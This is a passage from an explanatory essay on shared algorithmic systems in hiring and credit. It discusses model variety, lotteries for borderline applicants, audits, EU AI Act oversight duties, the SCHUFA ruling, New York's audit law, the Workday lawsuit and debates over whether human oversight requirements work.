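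### Variety, chance and audits

Even excellent reviewers leave some shared errors uncorrected, so other safeguards try to make organisations' decisions less alike, most obviously by having them use different models. The benefit depends largely on whether people get a second chance. Suppose a shared system misses 10% of tumours, while two less accurate systems each miss 13%, independently of each other. A patient who gets one opinion is better off with the shared system. For a patient who gets two opinions, the chance that both miss the tumour is 10% with the shared system and 1.7% with the different ones.

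Real systems make many of the same mistakes, which would reduce the gain from using a variety of models. Accuracy also mattered more than variety for the firms in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation. An employer that chose a weaker model for the sake of variety would make worse hires, while most of the benefit would go to applicants, so few employers are likely to do this voluntarily.

Jain and colleagues measure the severity of a bottleneck by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. An employer could also make a shared score less strict without changing supplier, by treating it as one consideration instead of a pass mark. But recruiters would have to weigh the other evidence, and participants in the résumé-screening experiment copied most of a system's bias even though its recommendations were only advice.

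Drawing lots for borderline cases is a more reliable way to loosen a pass mark. Suppose an employer can interview 50 of 100 borderline applicants, whose chances of doing well, as estimated by its model, are spread evenly between 45% and 55%. It can expect 26.25 of the top 50 to do well, compared with 25 if it draws lots among all 100. Ten employers using this model with a fixed pass mark would all reject the same 50 applicants, but if each drew its own lots, an applicant would have only a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all ten.

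Each employer has to draw its own lots, because if a vendor drew once for all its clients, the same applicants would again be rejected by all of them. Lots don't help applicants whom the model wrongly scores far below the cutoff, and they change who gets an interview without adding interviews. Some research funders already draw lots among borderline grant applications, so the method is practical, but this doesn't show how it would work in hiring.

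Interviewing applicants whose performance is hard to predict need not make selection worse. *Hiring as Exploration*, by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, uses records from a large American company to compare ways of choosing applicants for interview. One algorithm gave extra credit to applicants for whom its predictions were less certain, such as those with unusual backgrounds. The paper estimates that it would have chosen a stronger and more diverse group than the company's recruiters did. An algorithm without the extra credit also improved quality but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. These estimates come from past applications, so they do not show how recruiters would respond to the algorithm's choices. The extra credit also helps to correct a feedback loop, because the company learns how unfamiliar candidates perform.

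Audits across employers can reveal patterns that no single employer could see. Bommasani and colleagues' analysis of pymetrics is the best demonstration, but it required the vendor's cooperation and data that linked the same people across many companies. Without those links, an auditor can check whether each job disadvantages a group but cannot count the people whom every employer rejected. Someone also has to correct the problems that an audit finds.

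### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

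These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these requirements. The amendment also replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

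Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since flawed recommendations misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that the Act lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation and on how long oversight should last. They also argue that the Act's emphasis on transparency could encourage over-reliance.

European data protection law limits purely automated decisions, and the EU Court of Justice extended those limits to some credit scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, had given a lender a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are lawful only if the person explicitly consents,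 a contract makes them necessary, or a law that provides safeguards allows them.

The judgment makes it harder for organisations to avoid the rules by having a person merely pass on a score. But it is difficult to prove that someone draws strongly on a score. A lender that agrees with a score 95% of the time might be copying it or reaching the same conclusion from the same facts. Comparing decisions made with and without the score, as the study of Allegheny County's hotline staff did, would be better evidence.

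### New York's audits and the Workday case

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates that they use such a tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but does not have to examine age or disability.

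The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a person's judgement, and the city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. An employer that treats a score as one of several factors, with no more weight than the others, can conclude that the law does not apply. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Many of the others may have had no tool that the law covers, so these figures do not measure how many employers broke it. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller gave more direct evidence. It found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies that the city had already reviewed, where the city had found one.

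The rules also let several employers rely on one audit of their combined data. The combined figures can hide unfair results at individual positions, as they did at pymetrics. Auditing each position would be more informative, but each audit would draw on fewer applicants.

The main court test of shared hiring software in the United States is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its systems. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a provisional group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

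The dispute is over whether one piece of software has a common effect on people who applied to different employers, a central question about shared systems. The plaintiffs say Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In her 2025 ruling, Lin wrote that evidence common to all the applicants could show whether the system disadvantages older people, regardless of how much weight each employer gives its recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). She has since rejected Workday's argument that federal age law does not protect applicants from this kind of unintentional discrimination, and in July 2026 she refused to allow an early appeal (Morse, 2026, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*).

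In September the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent much larger groups, with claims based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that each customer sets up the software differently, that the employers made the decisions, and that there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data did not include it.

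Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most job applications end in rejection or silence and the applicants' accounts would not reveal a difference in rates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

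### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools are "designed with human oversight at their core". The legal scholar Ben Green has argued that such assurances can be harmful. For a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He argued that the requirement therefore makes faulty tools look safe, lets agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend, and shifts responsibility to front-line staff.

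Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), supports part of his diagnosis, warning that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

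One argument is that human oversight can work if organisations design and test it. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, accepts that people are often poor supervisors. It cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The article recommends randomised trials of oversight for every high-risk system, and argues that nobody should use a system in its existing form if people cannot prevent its biases. The Act as adopted has no such requirement.

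The evidence suggests that human oversight can work in some settings. Allegheny County's staff compensated for scores that were far too low, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI support. Both groups could examine independent evidence and had the authority to disagree. Most bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it did, so the authority to disagree is not enough. These examples do not refute Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, because his claim is about what organisations do when nobody has tested the oversight.

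The two positions are close on testing and disagree mainly about what should happen without a test. Green would keep the system out of use until the agency had justified it. That seems right where an error can lead to someone losing a home or a child, but it means worse decisions if the system would have done better than unaided staff. It is also unclear what agencies would do if legislators simply removed oversight requirements. Some might abandon a weak tool, while others might automate the decision completely, as the Australian government largely did with Robodebt.

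Realistic trials would be expensive, because good systems seldom err. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, a trial with only natural errors needs 10,000 cases to include about 100 errors. One reviewer handling 96 cases a day would take about 104 days, and a comparison group working without the system would add to that. A national benefits agency could afford such a trial, but a small employer would have to rely on one run by the vendor, whose reviewers might have more time and better training than the employer's own.
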